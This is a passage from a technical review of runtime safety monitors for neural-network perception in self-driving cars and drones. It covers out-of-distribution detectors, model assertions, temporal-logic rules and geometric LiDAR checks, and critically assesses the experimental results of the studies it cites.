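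Retraining on recordings of anomalies could also open a route for poisoning. An attacker could get images into the training set by placing strange objects where they will trigger the monitor. The team should apply the same source controls and screening to these recordings as to any other training data.

### Correcting the output instead of rejecting it

In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) keep the learned perception system running but make its output more cautious before the controller acts on it. If the camera system reports that the car ahead is 40 metres away, and the true distance in similar cases has ranged from 28 to 45 metres, the controller acts as if the car were 28 metres away.

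The method learns this range before the car drives. In a simulator, the researchers collected 5,000 pairs of true states and perception outputs under 20 sets of weather conditions. They used the pairs to train a Bayesian neural network, whose weights are probability distributions instead of fixed numbers. Querying it repeatedly with the same perception output $y$ gives a set of possible true states, $M^{-1}(y)$. The program then chooses the riskiest one:

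$$\hat x = \arg\max_{x \,\in\, M^{-1}(y)\, \cap\, R} J(x)$$

Here $R$ is the set of states from which the controller can keep the car safe, and $J$ measures risk, which rises as the car gets closer to the vehicle ahead or the edge of its lane. Miao and colleagues prove that the car stays safe if the true state is always in the predicted set and the controller would be safe with perfect perception.

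The researchers tested the method on simulated cruise control and lane keeping, with three roads, six weather conditions and three steering controllers. Without correction, the car crashed or left its lane in 45 of the 54 scenarios, all in rain and fog that they had chosen to be extreme. The correction made 33 of the 45 safe. In the scenarios it completed safely, the car took on average only 2.8% longer than with perfect perception, so the method didn't succeed merely by making the car drive very slowly.

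In the other 12 scenarios, the true state sometimes fell outside the predicted set, so the proof no longer applied. On held-out data, the set contained the true state 91.2% of the time. At 30 frames a second, an 8.8% miss rate would mean more than two misses every second. Miao and colleagues attribute the 12 failures to these misses, but the choice of controller seems to matter too, since nine of the failures involved the same steering controller and none involved the simplest one.

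The method also assumes that any action safe in the riskiest state is safe in less risky ones. That is reasonable when the only danger is the car ahead. But if a truck is following closely, braking hard because the car ahead might be 28 metres away could cause a collision with the truck when that car is really 45 metres away.

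## Monitors that compare inputs and activations with the training data

Much research on monitoring neural networks uses the training data as a reference. After training, developers store a summary of normal images, or of the activations they produce. In operation, the monitor measures how far each new frame is from that summary and raises an alarm if the distance exceeds a threshold.

Teams usually set the threshold using calibration images, which are normal images kept out of training. To reject 1% of normal frames, the team picks the score that 1% of the calibration images exceed. These images should show different physical signs from the training images. If a random split puts some of the 30 images of one sign in each set, the calibration scores will be too low and the monitor will reject too many new signs. A very low rejection rate also requires a large calibration set, since 2,000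 images can't determine a threshold that rejects one normal frame in 100,000.

### Image-property ranges

The simplest monitors measure a few properties of the whole image. Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, used four of them on a drone that stood in for an air taxi and looked for people on its landing site. Each property runs from 0 to 1:

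- **Brightness** is the average grey value of all pixels, divided by 255.
- **Saturation** is the average colour intensity, also divided by 255.
- **Entropy** measures how evenly the pixels use the 256 grey values, as a substitute for contrast. If $p(i)$ is the share of pixels with grey value $i$, it equals $-\tfrac{1}{8}\sum_i p(i)\log_2 p(i)$.
- **Edges** is the share of pixels at which an edge filter gives a value of at least 25.

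The team computes each property for every training image and fits a beta distribution (a flexible curve for values between 0 and 1) to the values. It then sets a cut-off beyond which there were too few training images to trust the network.

If the monitor rejects an image when any one property is out of range, the false alarms add up. Four checks that each reject 1% of normal images could together reject 4%. Separate ranges also miss unusual combinations, such as a dark image with strong colours. Torens and colleagues therefore combine the properties using the Mahalanobis distance, described below, which accounts for how the properties vary together.

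The researchers imitated a faulty camera on one of their 12 flights by sticking three layers of transparent tape over the lens. Brightness, saturation and entropy hardly changed, but the edge value never rose above 0.01 with the tape and never fell below 0.1 on the comparison flights. Any cut-off between 0.01 and 0.1 would have separated them perfectly.

This was a single, strong blur, and the researchers didn't measure how well the detector found people through the tape. They report that the share of people found rose from 51% to 87% with monitoring, but that gain came from excluding images taken outside the permitted altitude, speed and camera angle.

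Checks on whole-image properties are poor at detecting small changes. A mark of 5 by 5 pixels covers about 1% of a 48-by-48-pixel sign image, so it can change the average brightness by at most about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. The checks may also reject harmless scenes, such as an empty road under fresh snow, which has few edges.

### Autoencoder reconstruction error

An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds the image from that list. If the team trains it only on normal images, it should rebuild similar images well and unfamiliar ones badly. The monitor's score is the squared difference between the image $x$ and the rebuilt version $\hat x$:

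$$\alpha = \|x - \hat x\|^2$$

Cai and Koutsoukos (2022), in *Real-time out-of-distribution detection in cyber-physical systems with learning-enabled components*, tested this score on a simulated emergency braking system. A network estimated the distance to a stopped car from camera images. The researchers trained this network and the autoencoder on the same 8,160 images, with the simulator's rain setting between 0 and 20 out of 100. In one run with heavier rain, the distance error reached almost 9 metres and the car crashed. The autoencoder did poorly at rebuilding details such as the rain on the road, which raised the score.

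The score gives every pixel equal weight, including those that don't affect the monitored network. In a run with little rain, it rose because the autoencoder couldn't reconstruct a speed-limit sign, although the sign was irrelevant to the distance to the car ahead. Cai and Koutsoukos reduced this effect by weighting each pixel's error by that pixel's influence on the network's output. The weighting delayed the alarms by about four frames.

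An autoencoder can also fail in the opposite way, by rebuilding unfamiliar images well enough for the monitor to accept them. A capable autoencoder may do this because its training doesn't require it to rebuild such images badly.

Cai and Koutsoukos also tried deep support vector data description (SVDD), a network trained specifically for this purpose. It converts each image into a list of numbers, and training moves the lists for normal images as close as possible to a fixed centre. An image's score is the squared distance of its list from that centre. Computing the score took about 2.4 milliseconds per frame on a desktop graphics card. The autoencoder monitor was slower because it rebuilt each frame several times with random variations. With 20 reconstructions it took 65 milliseconds, which is too slow for a braking system that receives a frame every 50 milliseconds.

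### Confidence and energy

A monitor can also use values that the network has already calculated. The sign recogniser's last layer produces a raw score $s_c$ for each of its 43 classes, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{s_c}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

The highest probability is the network's confidence, and the monitor raises an alarm if that confidence falls below a threshold. This takes almost no extra computation. Correctly classified images tend to get higher confidence than misclassified or unfamiliar ones, but there are exceptions, such as the stop sign with the Post-it note. The probabilities always add up to 100%, even if the image shows no sign at all.

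Energy uses the same raw scores but also reflects how large they are:

$$E = -\ln \sum_j e^{s_j}$$

Suppose a network with three classes gives a clear stop sign the scores 9, 3 and 1, and gives part of an advertising poster 3, −3 and −5. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, which are the same for both images, so both get a confidence of 99.7%. The energy is −9.0 for the stop sign and −3.0 for the poster. A monitor that rejects energies above −6 would reject only the poster.

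Energy helps only if unfamiliar images produce lower scores. If an unfamiliar image produces one very high score, both monitors will accept it.

### Mahalanobis distance and nearest neighbours

Other monitors use the activations of a late layer as an image's features and measure how far they lie from those of the training images. The Mahalanobis distance takes account of how the features vary together:

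$$D(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu)}$$

Here $x$ is the list of features, $\mu$ is the average over the training images and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix.

Suppose there are two features, each with an average of 5 and a variance of 1. Their correlation is 0.8, so they usually rise and fall together. One new image has the features (7, 7) and another has (7, 3). Both lie 2.8 from the average in a straight line, but their Mahalanobis distances are very different:

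$$D(7,7) = \sqrt{\frac{2^2 - 2(0.8)(2)(2) + 2^2}{1 - 0.8^2}} \approx 2.1, \qquad D(7,3) = \sqrt{\frac{2^2 + 2(0.8)(2)(2) + 2^2}{1 - 0.8^2}} \approx 6.3$$

If the features follow a Gaussian distribution, 99% of normal images lie within a distance of about 3.0. The monitor would accept (7, 7) but reject (7, 3), where one feature is high and the other low.

For a classifier, the team can store an average for each class and score each input by its distance to the closest one. The method still assumes that the features of each class form a single oval cloud. If daytime and nighttime stop signs form two separate clouds, their average lies in the empty space between them, and the monitor would give its lowest score to images that resemble neither group.

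A nearest-neighbour monitor doesn't need this assumption. It stores the features of every training image and measures the distance from a new image's features to, for example, their tenth-closest neighbour. It should compare features rather than pixels because searching by pixel is slow. When Cai and Koutsoukos searched their 8,160 training images pixel by pixel, each frame took about two seconds.

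The repeated images in the sign dataset weaken this monitor because a single unusual sign supplies 30 similar images, enough to make anything that resembles it look normal. Even without repeated images, if the network's features for a stop sign fall among those of speed-limit signs, the distance will be small and the monitor can miss the error.

Chen and Wang (2025) tried a simpler version in their master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, *Enhancing Safety in AI-Based Object Detection for Autonomous Vehicles Through Out-of-Distribution Monitoring*, which an engineer at Volvo Cars supervised. Their monitor measured the straight-line distance between an input's features and the centre of the training features. It took these features from the object detector's own early stages, so it needed little extra computing.

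All the driving images came from a simulator. Images from one town used in training mostly had distances of 180 to 200, images from other simulated towns 220 to 260, and unrelated photographs, such as those of animals, 260 to 280. As Chen and Wang added more noise, the distance rose and the detector's accuracy fell steadily, which supports using distance as a warning sign.

Chen and Wang's proposed threshold of about 240 is harder to justify. It would reject many images from the other towns, although they report training the detector on images from seven towns. They tested the threshold on noisy images that scored between 235 and 245. Removing the flagged images raised the average overlap between detected and true objects from 0.0284 to 0.0354, where 1 would be perfect. They describe this as a 24.6% improvement, but the detector was nearly useless on these images with or without the monitor.

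### Boxes around normal activations

Instead of a distance, a box monitor uses the range of values that each feature took in training:

1. Run the training images through the finished network and keep the activations from those it gets right.
2. Divide the activations of each class into clusters of similar images.
3. For each cluster, store the lowest and highest value of every feature. These ranges form a box.
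4. In operation, raise an alarm if the activations lie outside every box for the class that the network outputs.

Suppose the monitor watches two neurons. For one cluster of stop signs, the first neuron's activation ranged from 0.2 to 0.9 and the second's from 1.1 to 2.0. A new image gives the point (0.5, 2.4). The first value is within its range, but 2.4 is above 2.0, so the point lies outside the cluster's box. The monitor raises an alarm unless another box for stop signs contains the point.

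Clustering keeps the boxes from covering too much empty space. Suppose a second cluster, of stop signs at night, has the ranges 2.0 to 2.8 and 0.1 to 0.6. A single box around both clusters would run from 0.2 to 2.8 and from 0.1 to 2.0, and would accept the point (2.5, 1.8), which lies outside both of the smaller boxes.

Activation-pattern monitors store only which neurons were on or off, and raise an alarm for a combination that no training image produced. They need less memory but do not record how active each neuron was. Such a monitor would accept (0.5, 2.4) because both neurons are on, as they are throughout the first box.

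When a monitor checks hundreds of neurons, even normal images often produce at least one activation outside its range. If each range covers 95% of normal images and the neurons are independent, a normal image has only a 0.6% chance of falling within all of 100 ranges. A practical monitor therefore has to use wider ranges or allow some activations to fall outside them.

In *Runtime Monitoring for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Object Detection Neural Networks*, Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues extended this kind of monitor to an object detector by counting the neurons whose activations fell outside their ranges. Separate ranges for each class suit a classifier, but a street image may contain cars, cyclists and pedestrians at once, and a pedestrian affects different neurons depending on where they stand in the image, and only some of the neurons in any case. They therefore used one range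 per neuron for all images, about two standard deviations either side of the neuron's average.

They tested the monitor on PolyYolo, a detector trained on Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes. They set the ranges with 500 images and used another 100 for calibration. The monitor raised an alarm if an image had more neurons out of range than about 95% of the calibration images. With the last layer before the output, the results were:

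| Test images | Flagged, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Unaltered Cityscapes images | 3 |
| Slight random noise | 7 |
| Medium random noise | 91 |
| Strong random noise | 100 |
| Scattered black and white pixels | 100 |
| Slight changes calculated to mislead the detector | 65 |
| Medium changes of this kind | 92 |
| Strong changes of this kind | 100 |
| KITTI, another driving dataset | 100 |
| A2D2, Audi's driving dataset | 100 |

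The monitor flagged only seven of the images with slight noise, although Hashemi and colleagues report that this noise greatly reduced the number of objects the detector found. They consider the noise less critical because the detector still found large objects, but this understates how much a missed pedestrian would matter.

The perfect results on KITTI and A2D2 are also hard to interpret, because the researchers don't report how well the detector performed on those images. KITTI also shows streets in a German city, so the monitor may have reacted to a different camera. If so, a carmaker that changed its camera supplier could get an alarm on every frame.

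### Combining evidence from several frames

To reduce false alarms, Cai and Koutsoukos combined evidence from several frames. They first computed a conformal p-value for each frame, which is the share of calibration images that score at least as high as that frame. If 20 of 2,000 calibration images score that high, the p-value is 0.01. Normal frames should give p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, while unfamiliar frames should give values near 0.

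The monitor then treats each frame as a bet that the p-value will be low. It starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it by a factor for every frame:

$$M_n = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \varepsilon\, p_i^{\,\varepsilon - 1}$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the factor is $0.5\,p^{-0.5}$. A p-value of 0.5 multiplies the stake by about 0.71, and a p-value of 0.01 multiplies it by 5. Three frames with a p-value of 0.01 raise the stake from 1 to 125.

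On evenly spread p-values, the factor averages 1, so the bet is fair, and its running total is called a martingale. If a martingale starts at 1 and is never negative, the probability that it ever reaches 100 is at most 1%. An alarm limit of 100 would therefore keep the probability of any false alarm at or below 1%, however long the drive lasted. This holds only if the frames are exchangeable, which means that every order of the same frames is equally likely.

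Driving frames aren't exchangeable, because one odd scene usually affects several frames in a row. A single scene could therefore raise the total to 125. If frames were independent, three in a row would all have p-values of 0.01 or less only once in a million cases. With the 80% correlation assumed for the alarm budget, the probability rises to 0.01 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64%.

During a long normal drive, the total typically shrinks to about 4 billionths after 100 frames, and it then takes 15 frames with a p-value of 0.01 to reach the limit. The monitor therefore has to restart regularly or use only the most recent frames. With a sliding window, the 1% bound applies to each window separately. At 30 frames a second, the total could exceed the limit in up to 1,080 windows an hour, even if the frames were exchangeable.

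Cai and Koutsoukos used windows of 10 to 20 frames with the SVDD monitor. They chose the length by measuring how quickly the correlation between scores fell as frames got further apart. In the braking test, it was below 0.1 for frames more than nine apart. But neighbouring frames within a window are still correlated, and they acknowledge that the p-values may not be independent. They set the alarm limits by experiment instead of using the 1% rule.

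With one setting, the SVDD monitor detected the heavy rain in all 92 runs that contained it and raised no false alarm in 108 normal runs. It detected the rain an average of 13 frames, or 0.66 seconds, after the rain exceeded the training range. That is slightly more than the 0.6 seconds available in the stop-sign example, although some of the delay came from the rain increasing gradually.

The lack of false alarms is weaker evidence than it appears. Cai and Koutsoukos seem to have chosen the limits using the same runs. If every run lasted about 7 seconds, like the one they describe in detail, the 108 normal runs total less than 13 minutes of driving. A monitor that averaged 14 false alarms an hour would have about a 5% chance of raising none in that time.

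In a test on real recordings from a Ford dataset, SVDD again made no errors on 50 normal and 50 unfamiliar sequences. The normal sequences matched a training drive on motorways and bridges in cloudy weather, while the unfamiliar ones showed sunny residential streets. Most distinctions a car would need to make are much harder than this.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

In all these experiments, success mainly means detecting unfamiliar images, but a vehicle's monitor needs to detect when the model is wrong. *Out-of-distribution detection is not all you need* (2023), by some of Ferreira's later collaborators on the survey of safety monitors, argues that these are different goals and that teams should judge a monitor by the model errors it catches.

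Suppose a sign recogniser processes 1,000 images, 100 of them unfamiliar. It misreads 20 of the unfamiliar images and 30 of the familiar ones. A monitor that flags exactly the 100 unfamiliar images would score 100% as an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector, but it would catch only 20 of the 50 errors and reject 80 correct answers.

The 2023 paper supports the argument with experiments on widely used image datasets. Very good results at detecting out-of-distribution inputs could give a false impression of safety, and comparing monitors by those results didn't identify the best one for catching errors.

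The driving experiments show both problems. Cai and Koutsoukos counted rain just above the training limit as OOD, although the error in the estimated distance remained very small. In another of their tests, an attacker painted lines on a simulated road to mislead a self-driving car. The monitors detected the lines in all 105 runs, but the car crashed in only 69. Conversely, the slight noise in the PolyYolo test caused many errors, while most of the images still passed as normal.

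Unfamiliar conditions are still relevant despite this argument. Ferreira and colleagues repeat the argument in their survey but recommend testing a monitor on every threat that the safety analysis identifies, because the monitor may catch errors well in one condition and poorly in another.

Researchers at the University of York took a different approach and kept "out-of-distribution" as a broad term. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, ask what an input is outside of, and give three examples for a traffic-sign detector:

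| Sign | Outside what? | What the team could do |
|---|---|---|
| A Chinese sign seen by a car built for Europe | The ODD | Restrict where the system operates |
| A rare sign with few training images | The part of the ODD that the data covers well | Collect more images |
| A sign the model failed to learn because of its training settings | What the model learned | Change the settings and retrain |

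A monitor that compares images with the training data may detect the Chinese sign and perhaps the rare one. It is unlikely to detect the third, because the training data contains similar images.

Hodge and colleagues also describe changes that are difficult to see in an image, such as a software module reporting temperatures in Celsius when the rest of the system uses Fahrenheit. They recommend that deployment plans include what the system does immediately after an alarm, how engineers assess the effect on safety and how they correct the cause. For example, if a new type of road sign repeatedly triggers alarms, the team has to decide whether the car can keep operating on roads with that sign until they have retrained the model.

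### Choosing monitors for the sign recogniser

The storage and computing costs differ widely. The figures below assume 512 features, 43,000 training images and three boxes per class:

| Monitor | Stored after training | Work per sign image | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image properties | A few cut-offs | A few operations per pixel | Misses small changes |
| Autoencoder | A second network | At least one extra network run | Reacts to irrelevant detail |
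| Confidence or energy | One threshold | 43 exponentials | Accepts confident errors |
| Mahalanobis distance | About 280,000 numbers | About 0.3 million multiplications | Misjudges classes with several clusters |
| Nearest neighbours | About 22 million numbers | About 22 million multiplications | Accepts anything like one odd training sign |
| Boxes | About 132,000 numbers | About 3,000 comparisons | Rejects normal images if it watches many neurons |

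The team could start with the edge and brightness checks, which need almost no computation and can reveal a dirty or badly exposed camera, and then add energy and Mahalanobis distance. It should use continuous recordings to compare the share of the recogniser's errors that each monitor catches at the same false-alarm rate. If two monitors catch mostly the same errors, adding the second increases false alarms but catches few additional errors. The calibration images should come from the trusted set, since poisoned images could distort the thresholds.

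## Monitors that check outputs against rules, other sensors and earlier frames

A monitor can detect some errors from contradictions in the model's output alone, without a summary of the training data. For example, if a detector reports a car in one frame, nothing in the next and the same car in the one after, at least one of those outputs is almost certainly wrong, even if the images look normal.

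### Model assertions

A model assertion is a short piece of code that checks a model's inputs and outputs and returns a score above zero when an error is likely. Kang, Raghavan and colleagues (2020), in *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models*, adapted the idea from ordinary software testing. They tried four assertions on vehicle detectors:

- **Flicker:** a vehicle may not vanish and return within a set time.
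- **Appear:** a vehicle may not appear and vanish again within that time.
- **Multibox:** three vehicle boxes may not overlap heavily.
- **Agree:** each vehicle that the LiDAR model reports, projected onto the camera image, must overlap a box from the camera model.

A team can also check whether an object's size is plausible at its reported distance. In an image from a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a pedestrian 1.7 metres tall and 20 metres away is 85 pixels tall. If the detector reports an 85-pixel pedestrian at 60 metres, that person would be 5.1 metres tall, so the class, the box or the distance must be wrong.

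Kang and colleagues inspected 50 randomly chosen alarms from each assertion. The detector was wrong in 100% of the multibox alarms, 98% of the agree alarms, 96% of the flicker alarms and 88% of the appear alarms. Some of these errors had higher confidence than 94% of the detector's boxes, so a monitor that flags low-confidence boxes would have missed them. Each assertion took at most 60 lines of code.

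These percentages are the share of alarms that were correct, so they leave out errors that raised no alarm. They also depend on how often the detector fails, and the camera detector used on the driving data was weak, initially scoring 10.6 out of 100 on a standard accuracy measure. Suppose an assertion raises a false alarm on one frame in 10,000. If the detector makes an error that the assertion can catch on one frame in 100, about 99% of alarms are correct. If a better detector makes such an error on only one frame in 100,000, about 9% of alarms are correct. False alarms come from real scenes that trigger the assertion, such as a transporter loaded with cars or a cyclist passing behind a van.

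Consistency rules can't catch a consistent error. If the sign recogniser reads a stop sign as a speed limit sign in all 30 frames of an approach, its output never changes and the monitor raises no alarm.

The same rules can check training labels, and Kang and colleagues used them to find human labellers' mistakes. In the sign dataset, all 30 images of one physical sign should have the same label. A contractor who can falsify at most 50 labels could therefore mislabel only one complete sign without breaking this rule.

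### Signal temporal logic

Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for rules about measurements that change over time. A formula starts from a comparison, such as "the gap is greater than 30 metres". "And", "or" and "not" combine comparisons, while "always", "eventually" and "until" specify when the comparisons must hold. A rule might require that the car always keeps its distance during the next two seconds, or that it keeps braking until its speed is zero.

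An STL monitor can also calculate robustness, the amount by which the car satisfies or breaks a rule. For a single comparison, this is the margin between the two sides. "And" and "always" take the smallest margin, "or" and "eventually" take the largest, and "not" reverses the sign. A negative result means the car broke the rule.

Suppose the gap $g$ to the vehicle ahead must stay above the distance the car travels in 1.5 seconds at its current speed $v$, throughout a two-second window. The rule and its robustness $\rho$ are

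$$\text{always}_{[0,2]}\big(g(t) > 1.5\,v(t)\big), \qquad \rho = \min_{t \in [0,2]}\big(g(t) - 1.5\,v(t)\big)$$

The car approaches a slower vehicle and begins to brake after half a second:

| Time (s) | Speed (m/s) | Required gap (m) | Reported gap (m) | Margin (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 20 | 30.0 | 33.00 | 3.00 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 30.0 | 31.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.0 | 19 | 28.5 | 29.25 | 0.75 |
| 1.5 | 18 | 27.0 | 28.00 | 1.00 |
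| 2.0 | 17 | 25.5 | 27.25 | 1.75 |

The robustness is 0.75 metres, the smallest of the five margins, so the car narrowly kept to the rule. A monitor could warn the planner when the margin falls below two metres, before the car breaks the rule. It can raise an alarm at the first negative margin, but it can only confirm that the car kept to the rule once the two seconds are over.

If a rule combines a distance with a speed, the team first has to put both margins on a common scale so that the monitor doesn't compare metres with metres per second.

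### When the gap comes from a learned component

The calculation shows only that the *reported* gap satisfied the rule. If the detector can overestimate distances by one metre, the true margin after one second could have been −0.25 metres. The team can subtract the largest possible error from every margin, but it often has no reliable limit on a neural network's error.

A missed vehicle is worse because the monitor can report its largest margin when the danger is greatest. Suppose the detector loses the car ahead after one second and reports the next vehicle instead, 90 metres away. The margin jumps from 0.75 to 61.5 metres. A second rule could limit how fast the gap may change, since no vehicle pulls away by 60 metres in an instant. That rule still wouldn't help if the detector never reported the car ahead. The monitor would then need an independent measurement of the gap, for example from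 radar.

### Embedding temporal logic

Conditions such as "a person is lying on the road" are hard to write as comparisons between measurements. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor et al., May 2026) proposes defining them with example images. A pretrained vision network converts each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that tends to be similar for similar scenes. The engineer supplies target images of the condition, which holds if the current frame's embedding is within a threshold distance $\epsilon$ of the nearest target image's embedding. Engineers can combine such conditions using the temporal operators "always", "eventually" and "until".

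In one example, a robot must not grasp an object, and the target images show the object not grasped. Over four frames, the distances from these images were 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427, with a threshold of 0.409. The robot grasped the object in the last frame, which broke the rule by exceeding the threshold by about 0.02. The method resembles a nearest-neighbour monitor, except that the target images show one named situation instead of all normal situations.

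Kapoor and colleagues set the threshold in two ways. The first maximises the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of detections that are correct) with recall (the share of true cases detected) and is 1 for a perfect monitor. The second uses conformal prediction to limit missed detections. For each of $n$ calibration runs, the program finds the largest distance at which the condition was still true. It then sorts these distances in ascending order and uses the one at position $\lceil(1-\alpha)(n+1)\rceil$. With 99 runs and an accepted error $\alpha$ of 10%, that is the 90th smallest. The guarantee requires whole runs to be exchangeable, not single frames, so correlation between neighbouring frames doesn't undermine it, although a change of road or weather still could.

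| Test system | F1 score of the method | F1 score of other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified car in a two-dimensional simulation, 100 runs | 0.80–0.85 | Not compared |
| Simulated robot arms, average of three tasks | 0.817 | 0.790 and 0.751 |
| Recordings of real robot arms | 0.813 | 0.390 for a vision-language model |

In the car simulation, the monitor agreed with the true state in more than 96% of cases, but high agreement is easy to reach if the condition is rarely true. For the rule about reaching a goal, the conformal threshold raised recall from 0.83 to 0.93 and lowered precision from 0.87 to 0.79. The comparison on real robots covers only five episodes, and the vision-language model was a small 2024 version of Qwen2-VL.

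None of the tests used road scenes. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on the vision network distinguishing the situations that matter. It did much worse on one sorting task, with an F1 score of 0.593. The method is a promising way to express rules for a car, but the evidence doesn't yet support relying on it to trigger braking.

### Geometric LiDAR checks

A simple algorithm can check a neural network's output if engineers can prove what the algorithm will detect. *Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) analyses one such algorithm, Depth Clustering, which separates obstacles from the road by geometry.

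A LiDAR has many laser beams stacked vertically. The algorithm starts with the lowest beam, which it assumes hits the road, and calculates the slope of the line between each pair of neighbouring points. On a flat road the slope is near 0 degrees, and on the back of a lorry it is 90. If the slope changes by more than a threshold, here 10 degrees, the algorithm marks an obstacle.

The proof for flat ground and exact measurements has two cases. If two neighbouring beams hit an upright obstacle, the slope must rise from 0 to 90 degrees within two steps, so at least one step is 45 degrees or more, well above the threshold. If only one beam hits the obstacle, the slope from the last road point to that beam must exceed the threshold. Bansal and colleagues extend the analysis to sloping surfaces, raised obstacles, hills and measurement noise. With the sensor they studied, the minimum detectable height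 stayed below 0.5 metres at distances up to 75 metres.

A limit like this sets a maximum speed. At 100 km/h, with the braking figures used for the stop sign, the car needs 64 metres to stop and travels another 8 while the brakes respond. That leaves less than 3 of the 75 metres, or under a tenth of a second, for scanning and processing. The algorithm takes 0.04 seconds on one core of a small onboard computer, but a LiDAR that scans ten times a second could take up the remaining time, so the car would have to drive slightly slower.

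Bansal and colleagues also tested the algorithm on 16 clear-weather scenes from Waymo's public dataset. Of 7,565 labelled obstacles that posed a collision risk, an automatic check counted 7,402 as detected. The researchers inspected the other 163 by hand and found no real misses. In 153 cases the labelled box was larger than the object or misplaced, and in ten the algorithm had split one vehicle into two boxes. Many of these obstacles are the same objects in successive frames, so the test covered fewer than 7,565 distinct objects. It also didn't measure how often the algorithm would brake unnecessarily.

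The guarantee holds only if the beams return a strong enough signal, which fog, rain, dust, smoke and very reflective, absorbent or transparent surfaces can prevent. At 75 metres, the obstacle must also be at least about 17 centimetres wide. It must be far enough away for one beam to hit the road in front of it, so the car needs extra sensors for anything closer than 6.7 metres.

*Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) uses this algorithm to check a complete driving system. If the algorithm finds an obstacle on a collision course that the neural detector missed, the safety layer takes corrective action. It doesn't need to classify the obstacle. In a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, the driving system kept changing its classification of a pedestrian and ignored her. *Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing* (2023) applies a similar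 check to an air taxi's landing site. It also compares the measured range with the expected distance to the site, to detect an obstacle that covers the landing target.

This check can't correct a misread sign, but it can still stop the car from hitting a vehicle at the junction if that vehicle comes within range early enough.

### Learned monitors of performance

Researchers at York and Oxford trained a second network to predict when conditions make the first one unsafe. Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, tested the idea on speed-limit signs from the German benchmark:

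1. Choose the factors likely to cause errors, here haze and blur.
2. Apply each at five strengths, in every combination, to 4,110 sign images. This produces 25 datasets and 102,750 images.
3. Measure the sign classifier's accuracy on each dataset.
4. Label each dataset with a response: drive normally if accuracy is at least 70%, limit the speed between 40% and 70%, and stop or hand over below 40%.
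5. Combine the labelled datasets and divide them into training and test images.
6. Train a network to predict the label from a single image.
7. Test that network on the remaining images.

The classifier was 98% accurate on the original images. Fifteen of the degraded datasets fell into the top category, seven into the middle and three into the bottom. The monitor predicted the correct category for 92% of the test images, compared with 60% for a monitor that always output "drive normally".

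Every image in a dataset gets the same label, whether or not the classifier classified it correctly. The monitor therefore learns to recognise haze and blur rather than individual errors, and would probably accept a clear image that the classifier misclassifies. The test may also have been too easy, because the random split allowed versions of one photograph into both the training and test sets, and the test used the same strengths of haze and blur as the training.

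Vardal and colleagues planned to explore more realistic image changes. They also suggested that a monitor for continuous data might wait for several risky inputs before warning. Two of them, Paterson and Habli, later worked with Hodge on the 2025 study about what an unfamiliar input falls outside of. That study gives a team a better way to diagnose the cause of an alarm, but it doesn't test this monitor on real fog or rain.

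### NASA's centreline-tracking case

The monitor in a NASA case study combines learned limits with written rules. The monitored neural network uses a wing-mounted camera to keep an uncrewed aircraft on the runway's centre line as it taxis, estimating the aircraft's sideways distance from the line and its heading angle. *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components* (He, Schumann and Yu, 2022) describes the monitor, and *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann, 2024) extends it.

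Before operation, a program called SYSAI runs the aircraft in a flight simulator under many conditions. Each run takes about three minutes, so SYSAI builds a statistical model of the results and concentrates new runs near the boundary between success and failure. Engineers use that boundary to set the limits in temporal-logic rules, which a second program, R2U2, checks during taxiing. For example:

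- The estimated heading must stay within 10 degrees of the runway's direction, apart from deviations shorter than two seconds.
- The aircraft may not be to the right of the line and pointing further right for more than ten seconds.
- The network's outputs may not jump suddenly or stay frozen for long.

The analysis found limits that would have been hard to guess. The designers had trained the network on images from 9 a.m., and the system stopped working in the afternoon, when the aircraft's own shadow fell across the runway. He and Schumann added a rule that allows operation only between 9:00 and 14:30. The 14:30 cutoff seems late, since they report that performance drops after 14:00, and the 2022 study found it satisfactory only until about 13:00.

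A dark spot of dirt on the lens was harmless over much of the image but dangerous near the horizon or the front wheel. The monitor compares a spot's position with a map of these areas, so it doesn't raise an alarm for every insect on the lens. If a spot covers a critical area, the monitor switches to a second network that performed worse overall but was less sensitive to dirt. If neither network is suitable, it switches to a conventional fallback. Another rule stops it from switching back and forth too often.

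All the experiments used a simulator, and He and Schumann don't report how many failures the monitor caught or how many false alarms it raised. Several rules also use the network's own position estimate, so they have the same weakness as a rule about a learned gap. The researchers added satellite navigation as a second source of position data but treat its measurements as unverified.

The most useful part of this case is its method. The sign recogniser's team could cover different parts of its images with artificial dirt, measure the errors, and set an alarm only for the areas where dirt increases them.

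### Missing rules and shared failures

Rules catch only the errors that someone thought to write a rule for. The time-of-day rule exists because SYSAI varied the time of day, and an analysis that varied only position and heading would not have found the shadow. Teams can collect rules from the safety analysis, simulation and errors in recorded drives, but the list will never be complete.

Cross-sensor checks have a different problem in that the sensors can fail together. Suppose a camera and a LiDAR each miss one object in 1,000. If their misses were independent, both would miss the same object once in a million. Now suppose the sensors miss objects only in fog, which affects 1% of objects, and each independently misses 10% of those. Each still misses one object in 1,000 overall, but both miss the same object once in 10,000, which is 100 times as often.

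The team has to measure how often sensors fail together in each kind of bad weather, because an average over all conditions hides these failures. Two learned detectors can also make the same mistake if they were trained on the same faulty labels. A map or a geometric algorithm doesn't have that weakness, although a map can be out of date.
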